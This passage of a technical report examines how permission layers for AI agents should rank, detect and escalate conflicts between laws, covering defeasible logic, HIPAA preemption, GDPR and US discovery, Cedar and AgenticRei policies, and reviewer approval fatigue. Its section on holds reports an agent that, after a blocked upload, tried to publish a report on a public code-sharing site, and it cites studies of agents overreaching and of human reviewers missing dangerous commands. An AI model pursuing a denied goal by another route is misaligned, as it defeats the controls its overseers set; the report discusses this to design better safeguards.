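Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, examine mathematically how a ranking can resolve contradictions in a body of rules. Their ranking is a partial order, meaning that it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. They call a lower-ranked rule more "exposed". Since a judge may need several rules to reach a verdict, they also compare sets of rules:

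- A set *C* is *strictly more exposed* than a set *B* if, for every rule in *B*, *C* contains a rule that ranks below it.
- A set *B* *determines* a verdict if the verdict follows from *B*, and every set that implies the opposite is strictly more exposed than *B*.
- The hierarchy *delivers* a verdict if some set of its rules determines it.

Suppose an EU rule *e* requires deleting a file after five years, a national rule *n* requires keeping it for ten, and a rule *p* governs where staff may park. Rule *e* outranks *n*, and *p* is unranked. When the file is six years old, *e* alone implies deletion. Any set of rules that implies keeping the file must include the lower-ranked *n*, so the ranking resolves the conflict in favor of deletion.

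However, the hierarchy no longer delivers the parking rule, *p*. As in the deontic explosion described earlier, *e* and *n* together imply everything, including that staff may not park where *p* lets them, and neither *e* nor *n* ranks below *p*. The paper's central theorem is that a hierarchy delivers exactly what follows from the rules that outrank at least one member of every contradictory set. Alchourrón and Makinson give a similar example, in which a contradiction among fundamental laws on arrest disables minor laws on pets. To avoid this, they select the relevant rules before using the ranking. A permission layer's applicability test does much of this selection.

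Delivery suits a company that builds its ranking gradually, because ranking two previously unranked rules can produce new verdicts but never removes an old one, as long as the existing rankings stay in place. The company's lawyers can therefore rank one pair of rules at a time without reopening earlier decisions.

Alchourrón and Bulygin (1981) argue in *The Expressive Conception of Norms* that ranking rules is substantially equivalent to deleting them. If a ranking always sets a rule aside in some type of case, the rule has no more effect there than if the legislature had repealed it. On this view, a judge who ranks two statutes changes the law. A developer who changes a priority number from 100 to 200 doesn't change the law but can stop the company from following a statute, so the change needs a lawyer's approval as much as a deletion does.

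### Deriving a decision from ranked rules

Guido Governatori and colleagues developed Defeasible Deontic Logic, which coders used for the Australian statutes described earlier. The logic avoids the parking problem because a contradiction in it doesn't imply every statement. It accepts a conclusion if at least one rule for the conclusion applies and every rule against it either doesn't apply or loses to an applicable rule for it.

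An invented example from Prakken illustrates this, and it translates directly even though he uses a different logic. The Dutch constitution gives everyone the right to submit written requests to the authorities. In his example, a prisoner sends one by fax.

| Rule | If | Then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | the request didn't come by ordinary mail | it isn't written | lower court |
| r2 | the request came by fax | it is written | higher court |
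| r3 | the sender is a prisoner | submitting it is prohibited | statute |
| r4 | the request is written | submitting it is permitted | constitution |

The priorities are *r2 > r1* and *r4 > r3*. The derivation has four steps:

1. The request came by fax, so r2 applies and supports "written".
2. r1 also applies and opposes "written", but it loses to r2. The request is written.
3. r4 therefore applies and supports "permitted".
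4. r3 applies and opposes it, but it loses to r4. The prisoner may submit the request.

A company with hundreds of rules needs to rank only the pairs that reach opposite conclusions. Nobody had to decide, for example, whether a court decision ranks above a statute, because those rules never directly conflict.

The two logics give different answers if a priority is missing. Without *r2 > r1*, the rules don't settle whether a fax is "written". In the standard version of defeasible logic, "written" is unproved, so r4 doesn't apply, nothing opposes r3, and the result is a firm prohibition. In Prakken's system, the argument for "written" is still "defensible", meaning neither accepted nor rejected, and this is enough to prevent the prohibition from being established. A permission layer should follow Prakken here and escalate the request, because a definite denial would depend on an unresolved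 legal question.

Other versions of defeasible logic carry the doubt forward in the same way, so a company can change how doubt is handled without changing the rule language. Governatori and colleagues showed that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, so speed is not an obstacle.

### When legislation sets the priority

Sometimes the legislature or a regulator has already decided which law prevails. Under US preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law, but a federal law can also leave room for the states. For example, under 45 CFR 160.203 (eCFR, *Preemption of State Law*), a federal HIPAA rule displaces a "contrary" state rule unless an exception applies. The main exception preserves state health privacy laws that are "more stringent" than the federal rule.

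A state rule is contrary to federal law if an organisation cannot comply with both, or if the state rule obstructs the federal law's purposes. Suppose HIPAA permits a clinic to share an HIV test result and a state requires the patient's written consent. The clinic can comply with both by getting consent, so the state rule is not contrary under the first test. According to HHS, the US health department, a more stringent state rule on HIV information would prevail even if it were contrary.

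"Stricter wins" is therefore the law's own priority rule here. But the regulation defines strictness differently for each subject:

| Subject of the state rule | The more stringent rule |
|---|---|
| Sharing a patient's data with others | permits less sharing |
| The patient's access to her own data | gives her more access |
| Information for the patient about uses and rights | gives her more information |
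| Records of disclosures | requires more detail or longer retention |

Deny-overrides gives the wrong result in the second row. HIPAA gives patients no right to read a therapist's separate psychotherapy notes, and a clinic may have encoded this as "deny access". If a state gives patients that right, its law is more stringent, and the clinic has to show them the notes. A deny-overrides engine, in which any prohibition wins, would refuse access and break state law.

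State laws on reporting disease or child abuse also remain in force, even though they require more disclosure. The health secretary can preserve other contrary state laws, for example to prevent fraud. That decision lasts until the secretary revokes it or either law materially changes, so the layer has to store the reason the state law takes priority and check it again when either law changes.

In guidance archived in 2008, HHS declined to decide whether particular state rules were more stringent, so a company that operates in all fifty states needs its own lawyers to compare the laws. They have to compare individual provisions, because one state's law may be stricter about sharing but laxer about access.

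### Strictness is only a partial order

The natural definition of strictness for software is that policy *A* is at least as strict as policy *B* if *B* also allows everything that *A* allows:

*allowed(A) ⊆ allowed(B)*

In many pairs of policies, neither is stricter than the other, as when one permits only emails and the other permits only payments. The company can apply both, which is deny-overrides again, but that works only where refusing is lawful.

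In Microsoft's draft, one policy is "stricter than" another if it is at least as restrictive on every listed setting and more restrictive on at least one. This also gives a partial order. For example, a policy with a limit of 5 tool calls and a timeout of 600 seconds is neither stricter nor laxer than one with a limit of 20 calls and a timeout of 60 seconds.

The draft judges strictness partly by counting each policy's blocked patterns, the words and phrases that an agent may not include in a tool call. Suppose policy *A* blocks "cake", "tea" and "lunch", while policy *B* blocks "passport number" and "diagnosis". If their other settings are the same, *A* counts as stricter, even though it lets an agent send out diagnoses. The test also ignores the list of allowed tools, so a policy that allows every tool can count as stricter than one that allows only a calendar. A company that used this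 test to implement "the stricter law wins" could select the wrong law. Checking whether *A* blocks everything that *B* blocks would fix the counting problem.

### A hierarchy in dispute

A priority rule helps little while governments disagree about which of them ranks higher. On 1 July 2026 the FTC announced a proposed policy statement on the "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to a critical article, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026), the FTC reasons that companies market AI as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible, and steering a model toward other goals without telling them is deceptive. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC warned companies they risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

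In the FTC's view, a developer who adjusts a model to satisfy a state law might therefore violate federal law. This view doesn't justify a rule that "federal law prevails over state law", because only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can displace a state statute, and a proposed policy statement doesn't do so. The legal theory is also disputed. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer, and Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government isn't allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth.

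Congress could settle whether federal or state AI law prevails. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would still leave disputes over which laws target development and which target use. States have continued to pass AI laws despite President Trump's warning not to, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports.

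Companies may not need to decide which regime prevails. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the risk as arising when a developer changes outputs *without clearly disclosing it*. If that is right, a company can avoid the conflict by following the state law and telling its users about the change.

The state law may also no longer be in force. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the Colorado law named in the FTC's proposal, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination", was no longer in force when the FTC made the proposal. A permission layer that assigned this law a priority would be ranking a rule that no longer applies.

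### Request A: two legal systems with no common superior

The American states share a Congress and a Supreme Court, but no legislature or court has authority over both sides of the conflict in Request A. A US court has ordered the parent company to produce a German customer's file, and the GDPR restricts sending it.

The classical maxims don't help here. Relac quotes Kelsen, who in his early work treated the priority of later law as a logical principle, but only for rules that "belong to the same system". Michaels and Pauwelyn (2012) note in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?* that international lawyers often want to see their field as one system, partly because this lets them use the maxims. Carpentier explains in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* that Kelsen later came to think instead that a conflict can be resolved only if the law happens to contain a rule for resolving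 it. Each side in Request A has such a rule, but neither rule binds the other side.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The American order alone therefore doesn't justify the transfer. But Article 48 still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds. One of these, Article 49(1)(e), covers transfers necessary for legal claims, in nearly the same words as the exception to the duty to erase in Request B. The European Data Protection Board, the EU's group of national regulators, accepts that this ground can cover American discovery. It tells companies to check first whether anonymised data would be enough, then data with the names replaced by codes, and to send identifiable data only if neither would do.

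*The American rule.* In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued the French manufacturers and demanded documents from France. The manufacturers argued that French law forbade disclosure and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's authorities to collect evidence. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that American judges should consider comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws and interests, by weighing five factors. A judge might assess those factors in Request A as follows.

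| Factor | Request A |
|---|---|
| How important the documents are to the case | Unknown until the parties argue about it |
| How specific the request is | Favours production: it names one customer's file |
| Whether the information originated in the US | Against production: it came from Germany |
| Whether there is another way to get it | Against production if a treaty request would work |
| Which country's important interests would suffer more | Disputed |

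Germany refused treaty requests for such documents for decades but has accepted narrow ones since 2022, so the fourth factor changed without any change in American law.

The Supreme Court set no weights for these factors, so software that scored them would need weights from someone else. One factor favours production, up to two oppose it, and the others are open, so the choice of weights would determine the result. The last factor compares a German interest in privacy with an American interest in fair trials, and no database contains that comparison. The judge can also change the facts being weighed. For example, ordering the parties to keep the file confidential reduces the harm to the customer.

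Four justices in *Aérospatiale* wanted a stronger presumption that courts would use the Hague Evidence Convention first, partly because they thought American judges would tend to favour American interests when weighing the factors case by case. Later decisions give that worry some support. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a federal court in California ordered a company to produce an employee's emails from Britain without redactions, despite the GDPR. A model trained on past rulings might predict fairly well what an American judge will order, but a German regulator isn't bound by that order and can still fine a German subsidiary that complies with it.

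The CLOUD Act of 2018, a US law on electronic evidence, puts a similar test into a statute. It requires email and cloud storage providers to comply with legal demands for data they control, even if they store it abroad. A provider can ask the court to cancel a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying would risk breaking the law of a foreign government that has an agreement with the US under the Act. The court weighs factors such as the likely penalties abroad, the customer's links to the US, and how much the investigation needs the data.

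The conditions for asking are easy to encode: the customer's nationality and residence, the country's status, and a 14-day deadline, but the weighing is as hard to encode as in *Aérospatiale*. This procedure doesn't cover Request A, which comes from a civil case against the parent, but it could matter if American prosecutors asked the subsidiary's cloud provider for the same file.

In Request A, the company can encode the European exception instead of trying to rank the two laws:

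*forbid sending a personal field to the US unless a lawyer has recorded that Article 49(1)(e) covers it*

The agent can prepare the file for that decision by separating out the technical drawings, replacing names with codes, and listing each remaining field with the passage of the court order that calls for it. If the lawyer concludes that twelve of forty fields are necessary for the lawsuit, the GDPR permits the transfer of those twelve, and the conflict over them is resolved without anyone deciding which country's law prevails.

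If the court insists on the other twenty-eight, the conflict is real. The company can ask the judge to narrow the order, or ask the other side to use the treaty. If both refuse, management has to choose which law to risk breaking, and the layer should record the choice as the company's own decision. An entry such as "US order prevails over GDPR" would imply a legal hierarchy that doesn't exist.

### AgenticRei's named priorities

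A policy language needs a way to state which rule prevails when a real priority exists. In AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built for AI agents, a priority is a separate statement that names two rules and specifies which prevails. AgenticRei uses Rei, an older policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (waivers of obligations).

For each tool call or message to another agent, the software extracts the actor, the requested action, and its target. It discards any credentials from issuers the policy doesn't trust, and a logic engine then looks up the matching rules. If the engine fails or finds no rule, the software refuses the call.

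In one example, a company prohibits exporting regulated data. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from the company's compliance authority, which the policy names. A third statement gives the permission priority over the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or with one from another issuer, is still refused.

Another example combines all four kinds of rule. A payments agent may not make high-value payments on its own, but approval from the treasury department overrides this prohibition. After making an approved payment, the agent has a duty to file a currency report with the US Treasury within 15 days, unless a dispensation waives that duty for an exempt customer. The engine registers the duty before the agent receives the result of its call, and alerts someone if the deadline passes. The engine does not control whether the agent files the report.

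The printed rules also show how easily an encoding can go wrong. The permission tests for treasury approval but not for the size of the payment. The policy denies anything without a permission, so it would block a small payment that lacked approval. It would also require a report for a small payment that had approval. The legal duty is narrower than in the example, because US currency reports concern large *cash* transactions. Joshi and colleagues offer the rules as an illustration, but a bank that copied them would file many unnecessary reports.

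In preliminary measurements on one machine, the prototype took under 10 milliseconds per decision, including less than 1 millisecond for the logic engine, which is fast enough to check every call. But it only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with the trusted one without verifying a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name would pass. Work to connect the prototype to commercial agent software is still in progress, and it has no tool for finding conflicts before the rules go live. The evidence consists of worked examples and timings, with no trial on real company policies.

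### Rewriting a priority as an exception

Joshi and colleagues say that the export policy can't be expressed in a "flat-list engine", their term for engines such as Cedar that lack priorities between named rules. For the decision itself, this is wrong. Cedar can express the priority as an exception inside the prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated }
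unless { context has issuer &&
         context.issuer == Authority::"compliance" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated && context has issuer &&
       context.issuer == Authority::"compliance" };
```

When a request has the right credential, the permit matches and the prohibition doesn't, so Cedar allows the export. With no credential or one from another issuer, the prohibition matches and Cedar denies the export, even if a project team has its own rule permitting exports. AgenticRei makes the same decisions. The policy names the trusted issuer, as Joshi and colleagues require, but the company's software has to verify the credential before calling Cedar. The test *context has issuer* keeps Cedar from skipping the prohibition when a request has no credential.

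The same method works for any fixed set of permits and prohibitions with a consistent ranking. For each prohibition *F*, let *P₁* to *Pₖ* be the permits that outrank it. The rewritten prohibition is:

*F and not (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₖ)*

Rewriting priorities as exceptions makes the rules harder to maintain. Ten prohibitions and twenty permits need only thirty places in a ranking, but may need up to 200 exceptions. Each permit's conditions then appear in several rules, and if someone updates one copy but not another, the engine will enforce an out-of-date exception. A general priority such as "EU law prevails over national law" also covers future rules, whereas the exceptions have to be regenerated whenever a rule changes.

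The log loses information as well. When Cedar allows the export, it reports the permit as the reason, and the prohibition doesn't appear because it didn't match. An auditor can't tell from this entry that the compliance authority overrode a ban. AgenticRei's priority is a separate statement that a higher authority can approve or withdraw without editing the ban itself. (A later section covers signed priority declarations.)

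Joshi and colleagues point out that Cedar can't express obligations or waivers, so the rewriting loses those too. The gateway could look up which permit matched and start the reporting duty itself, but the duty, its deadline and any waiver would then be in the gateway's code.

A company can combine the two approaches by keeping the rules, priorities and reasons in a source file that lawyers maintain, and having a program generate the Cedar rules from it. The program can also label each exception with the priority it came from, so that the gateway can log the overridden prohibition. Cedar would then make the decisions, and the lawyers would never need to edit an "unless" clause by hand.

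## Detecting conflicts and reporting them

A priority rule or an exception can settle a conflict only if somebody knows the conflict exists, and most policy engines don't reveal it. Cedar, for example, gives the same answer in three quite different situations:

| Rules that match | Cedar | Microsoft's draft, by default | What the company needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit and a prohibition | deny | follows the higher priority | Check whether the permit stands for a duty |
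| Two prohibitions | deny | deny | Usually nothing |
| None | deny | allow | Decide whether a rule is missing |

Cedar also returns a list of the rules that determined its decision. For a refusal, these are the prohibitions that matched, so an empty list means that none matched. But the list leaves out any permit that a prohibition overrode, so a conflict between two laws looks the same as agreement.

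First-match evaluation loses more information about conflicts. In an example from Microsoft's draft, an agent's own rule "allow-read" has priority 50 and a company-wide rule "block-all" has priority 10. By default the engine stops at "allow-read" and never evaluates "block-all", so nobody can recover the conflict from the log.

Microsoft does require better reporting when the engine compares competing decisions. The result must include the winner, the strategy used, the number of candidates, a flag for a genuine conflict, and a trace of how the engine chose. With deny-overrides in the same example, "block-all" wins, the flag is true, and the trace records that the engine found one deny rule. However, the flag and the trace aren't among the fields required in every audit entry, so an engine could discard both and still meet the audit requirement.

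The flag is true if the candidates include both an allow and a deny, which includes many cases where refusing would satisfy both laws. It misses cases where every rule is a prohibition and the company has no lawful option. This would happen with the call notes in Request B if one law forbade deleting them and another forbade keeping them.

### What a conflict report should contain

A useful report lets a person decide without having to reconstruct the case. For the call notes, it might look like this:

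| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete the notes of four phone calls with this customer |
| Decisions | US preservation order: deny. GDPR Article 17: undetermined |
| Kind of conflict | Possible duty against a prohibition, so refusing may be unlawful |
| Open question | Does the exception for legal claims cover these notes? |
| Current state | The notes are still in place, and nobody is using them |
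| Deadline | One month after the customer's request |
| If nobody answers | The notes stay, and the head of legal gets the case a week before the deadline |
| Who may decide | A data-protection lawyer |
| Who may read this | The legal department |

The kind of conflict matters most because it shows whether a refusal is final. The report should also give the version of each rule and the source of each fact, so that a lawyer can tell a legal problem from a typing error. The report's last two fields keep it from people who lack the authority to act on it or the right to see it.

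### Finding conflicts before deployment

A company can find many conflicts before an agent proposes anything. Testing sample requests helps, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of. To cover every case, the company can analyze the rules logically with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

AWS gives an example with two rules about refunds:

- *permit*: the customer's tier is Gold and the amount is below $100
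- *forbid*: the tier is Gold or Platinum and the amount is below $500

To find out whether the rules can disagree, the analysis joins their conditions with "and":

*tier = Gold and amount < 100 and (tier = Gold or tier = Platinum) and amount < 500*

A request to refund $20 to a Gold customer matches both the permit and the prohibition, so the solver can return it as proof of a conflict. The solver can also check whether any request matches the permit but not the prohibition. None does, so the permit never has any effect.

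Suppose someone lowers the prohibition's limit to $50. The $20 refund still matches both rules, but a $75 refund goes through, so the permit has some effect. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a built-in "Forbid Overrides" check, which reports a permit only if prohibitions block everything it allows. It would report the original pair of rules but miss the revised pair. Ignoring partial overlaps makes sense for ordinary security rules, since prohibitions are supposed to narrow permits. But most legal conflicts are partial, like the one in Request B, where the preservation order blocks only some deletions.

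Cedar's command-line tool has a more suitable test, MatchesDisjoint, which checks whether any request can match both of two rules and prints an example if so. Each run covers one pair of rules and one type of action, so ten prohibitions and twenty permits need up to 200 runs. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) reports that similar queries took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. At that speed, 200 runs would take about 12 seconds. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

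SymCert is a framework for building such analyses along with proofs that they are correct. A solver's raw answer may describe an impossible situation, such as a category of courses that contains itself. SymCert repairs these answers so that developers see a request that could occur under the application's data definitions. The request may still make no sense if those definitions are too loose. For example, if they allow negative refunds, the solver may report a conflict over a refund of minus $5.

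Cedar can't represent duties, but its analysis tools can help find conflicts that involve them. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can be written as Cedar policies. The company could write an extra rule, used only for analysis, that matches every deletion the GDPR requires, then run MatchesDisjoint on that rule and each prohibition on deleting. Any request the tool prints is a deletion that is both required and prohibited. Cedar rules can also carry labels, such as *@duty("GDPR Article 17")*. The engine ignores these labels when it decides, but other software can read them and report that a refusal may have breached a duty.

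The same technique can show what a change in the rules does. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Margrave, an early tool that finds requests on which two versions of a policy give different decisions. Racket's manual, *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, uses it to compare two versions of a conference's rules on reading submitted papers. Margrave finds that the decisions differ for someone who is both an author and a reviewer and has been assigned a paper despite a conflict of interest, a combination a tester could easily overlook. *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis* (Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, 2010) applied the approach to overlaps and conflicts among firewall rules.

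Comparing rules in pairs isn't always enough. Suppose a company has three rules about a file:

1. Keep it for seven years.
2. After five years, move it to the group's archive in Ohio.
3. Never store it outside the EU.

The company can follow any two of these rules, but not all three. Logicians call a conflicting set minimally unsatisfiable if removing any one member makes the rest possible to satisfy together. A report can list just these three rules and leave out the other five hundred. The company could then see that changing its own archive rule would let it follow both laws.

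A tool has to find these sets in the encoded laws, however. *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates contradictions from a list of names. For four names, its formula asserts the first, makes each later one follow from those before it, and then denies that all four hold together. Any four names would produce a contradiction. Given "GDPR_Consent", "HIPAA_Disclosure", "DataPortability" and "RetentionLimit", the system produced one, along with a language model's explanation that the GDPR's right to data portability conflicts with HIPAA. The explanation reads well, but the contradiction came from the formula, not from either law. A conflict report should therefore cite the provisions and encoded rules behind it, so that a lawyer can check them.

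### Finding conflicts at run time

Analysis before deployment shows that two rules can match the same request, but whether they do may depend on facts that change daily, such as which customers' records a court has frozen. To detect a conflict as it happens, the layer needs the decision from each regime before it combines the decisions.

With Cedar, a company can keep a separate set of rules for each regime and send every request to all of them. The result then needs some interpretation, because Cedar itself returns only allow or deny:

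| Cedar's response for one regime | What the layer should record |
|---|---|
| Allow, no errors | permit |
| Deny, with a prohibition listed | deny |
| Deny, nothing listed, no errors | not applicable |
| An error, and no prohibition listed | undetermined |

The last row is necessary because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. The layer can then compare the regimes' decisions, look for duty labels and write a report. Speed shouldn't be a problem. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that a typical decision takes under a millisecond, even with hundreds of rules, so ten regimes would add perhaps ten milliseconds. Before enforcing a new regime's rules, the company can run them in AgentCore's log-only mode and count the conflicts they would cause.

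Run-time detection finds only conflicts over actions that the agent proposes. When an agent requests its list of tools from AgentCore, the gateway leaves out any tool that the current rules would always forbid. This is good security, since a model is unlikely to misuse an unlisted tool, but it can also hide conflicts. Suppose a customer asks for their data to be erased while a court order freezes all deletions. The deletion tool isn't on the agent's list, so the agent never proposes the erasure and the engine never detects the conflict, even though the GDPR's deadline is running. The layer should therefore start checking for conflicts when the customer's request arrives, whether or not the agent acts on it.

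### The Regulation Record draft

The most detailed proposal for reporting legal conflicts is *Constitutional AI Protocol* (Sato, 2026), a draft technical standard. It defines a "Regulation Record", a structured file that represents one legal provision. Each record contains a plain-language summary, the countries where the provision applies, the facts needed to check it, its start date, and the events that should trigger a review. Compliance specialists write the records, and a compiler turns them into Cedar rules. A developer would import a package of GDPR records like any other software library.

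Each record must list its known conflicts with other records. There are four types:

| Conflict type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | The records require incompatible behaviour in the same situation |
| Jurisdiction overlap | Different laws cover the same territory |
| Confidence-gradient overlap | Both records watch for the same thing, such as money laundering, at overlapping levels of suspicion |
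| Priority ambiguity | Both apply, and neither states which prevails |

For each conflict, the record's author selects one of four strategies:

| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| This record takes priority | The compiler encodes the priority |
| The other record takes priority | The compiler encodes the priority |
| Operator declares priority | The compiler reports an error and produces no rules until the company decides |
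| Jurisdictional conflict | The compiler marks the rules, and the engine escalates any request to which both apply |

The compile-time error is the best idea in the draft, because the agent can't start work while a known conflict is unresolved. To clear the error, the company has to supply a signed declaration that names the two records, the one that prevails, the legal basis, the person who authorised the choice, and the date. The declaration goes into the audit record, so a regulator can later see who chose to follow one law over the other and why.

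The compiler must also detect undeclared conflicts that are visible from the records alone. At run time, the engine detects conflicts that depend on particular facts.

Sato's examples show how easily the system could rank laws that don't need ranking. The sample declaration gives a national law on reporting diseases priority over the GDPR, because a patient may have withdrawn consent. But the sample GDPR record lists "legal obligation" as a separate lawful basis, so a mandatory report doesn't need consent. The declaration also cites Article 9(2)(i), which is an exception within the GDPR, not a rule that national law prevails.

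In another example, Japan's privacy law and the GDPR both limit what a company may do with personal data, and the company has to declare which takes priority. The company could probably comply with both, but declaring a priority might lead the compiler to disable one. The example is also labelled "jurisdiction overlap", although one record covers only Japan and the other only EU countries.

The draft has more basic problems too:

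- *Priorities.* The compiler must encode them with "the Cedar priority mechanism", but Cedar has none, so the prohibition would still win. The compiler would have to turn each priority into an exception, or other software could apply it outside Cedar, as NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes for a permission service with its own configurable priorities.
- *Permits.* All seven sample records contain prohibitions and none contains a permission. Compiled on their own, they would make Cedar refuse every request.
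- *Duties.* A record can state a prohibition or a permission, but it has no general field for a duty to act. The one deadline for reporting to an authority is part of what happens after a refusal.
- *Choice of law.* If one session involves several countries, the draft doesn't specify how the engine selects the right country's record. Sato lists this as an open issue.

The draft's legal status is also weak. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and this one is an individual's submission that the IETF has not endorsed. It is dated 10 June 2026 and expires after six months. Two sample records name the European Data Protection Board and the US Treasury's financial-crime unit as their certifiers, but these certifications only illustrate the format. Their signatures are placeholders, and they are not evidence that either regulator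 has approved anything.

### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Escalation works only if the request reaches someone who can lawfully decide it, and who that is depends on what is missing. A records clerk can supply a customer's address, a lawyer can decide whether an exception applies, and only senior management should choose which of two laws to risk breaking. If all three questions went to whoever started the agent, a sales assistant could be asked to make that last choice.

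Sato's draft is inconsistent about whether a refusal based on national law can be bypassed. Its overview rules this out, but its sample GDPR record offers an "operator exception", which no company has the authority to grant itself.

While the request waits, the layer needs a "held" state with a time limit and a default result if nobody answers. The agent also has to stop pursuing the same goal by other means. Practitioners raise this problem in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals make permission decisions, which discusses what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site and was stopped by an automated check. A hold on Request A should cover every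 route by which the customer's file could reach the parent, including a summary pasted into an email.

### How carefully people review

Even the right person may approve a request without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands.

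In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own projects. The commands were also plainly destructive, whereas a legal conflict may look like an ordinary email. Even so, the catch rate is low enough to rule out some easy remedies, such as adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they would catch only about 25%.

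Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later.

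That group saw fewer prompts than people who reviewed every action (an average of 10.9, against 18), but its rate of blocking unwanted actions was about 20 percentage points lower. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in the group. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause, but it shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions and that telling an agent to "ask a person" can be a way to avoid making a rule.

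The content of the prompt matters as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a bare command like this. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often.

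A permission layer should therefore escalate each legal question once, rather than for every call it affects. If one court order holds up 300 deletions, a lawyer can decide which kinds of record the exception covers, and the layer can apply that decision to all 300 until the order changes. The prompt should describe the effect in plain words, including whether anyone can undo it. The company can also check that its reviewers are still reading the prompts by occasionally inserting a test case with a known answer, as in Anthropic's experiment.

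### Request D: when the report is itself a disclosure

In Request D, a customer asks why her payment is late. It is late because the subsidiary has reported it as suspicious. The EU's payment services directive requires a provider that refuses a payment to give its reasons where possible, unless other law prohibits this. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive forbids telling the customer about the report, and requires member states to restrict people's right to see their personal data where necessary. These exceptions remove most of the conflict between the duties to inform her and the duty to keep the report secret, so the agent must not mention the report.

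The permission layer can still accidentally reveal that a suspicious-activity report exists. If an agent receives the error "denied: suspicious-activity report pending", it may repeat the message to the customer, as with the sanctions refusal in Request C, and here telling the customer would itself be the breach.

Sending a conflict report is therefore an action that needs its own permission check, with a recipient and a purpose. In Cedar, the prohibition might be:

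```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"readReport", resource)
when { resource.regime == "money-laundering" }
unless { principal in Group::"reporting-officers" };
```

A separate permit would give the reporting officers access. The customer's account manager would be refused, even though he normally handles her complaints, and so would the agent. The parent company's American lawyers may have to be refused too, because the directive forbids disclosure to third parties as well as to the customer, and its exceptions for sharing within a corporate group are mainly for financial institutions.

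Sato's draft includes a sample record for suspicious-activity reports, but it handles their confidentiality badly. The record lists who should be told, starting with the compliance officer, but the format has no field for who must *not* be told. The record also sets an option that passes the alert to related agent sessions, one of which may be talking to the customer. Each refusal carries a code that identifies the legal provision behind it. Sato treats that code as harmless metadata, but "sar_obligation" next to this customer's payment reveals that the payment is linked to a suspicious-activity report.

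The wording of the agent's reply can also reveal a suspicious-activity report. Suppose the subsidiary delays 1,000 payments a month, ten of them because of such reports. If the agent explains the other 990 delays in detail and writes "Your payment is under review" only for those ten, anyone who knows the pattern can infer that a report caused the delay. If all 1,000 customers get the same sentence, each can infer only a 1% chance of a report. The sentence has to be true in every case, so somebody must be reviewing the ordinary delays too. Customers with ordinary delays then get a less helpful answer.

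The gateway should take this reply from an approved text rather than let the agent write its own, because the engine can't reliably check free text for hints. It should also send the reply at the usual speed, because if ordinary answers take a minute, a two-day delay for escalated ones would also be a hint.

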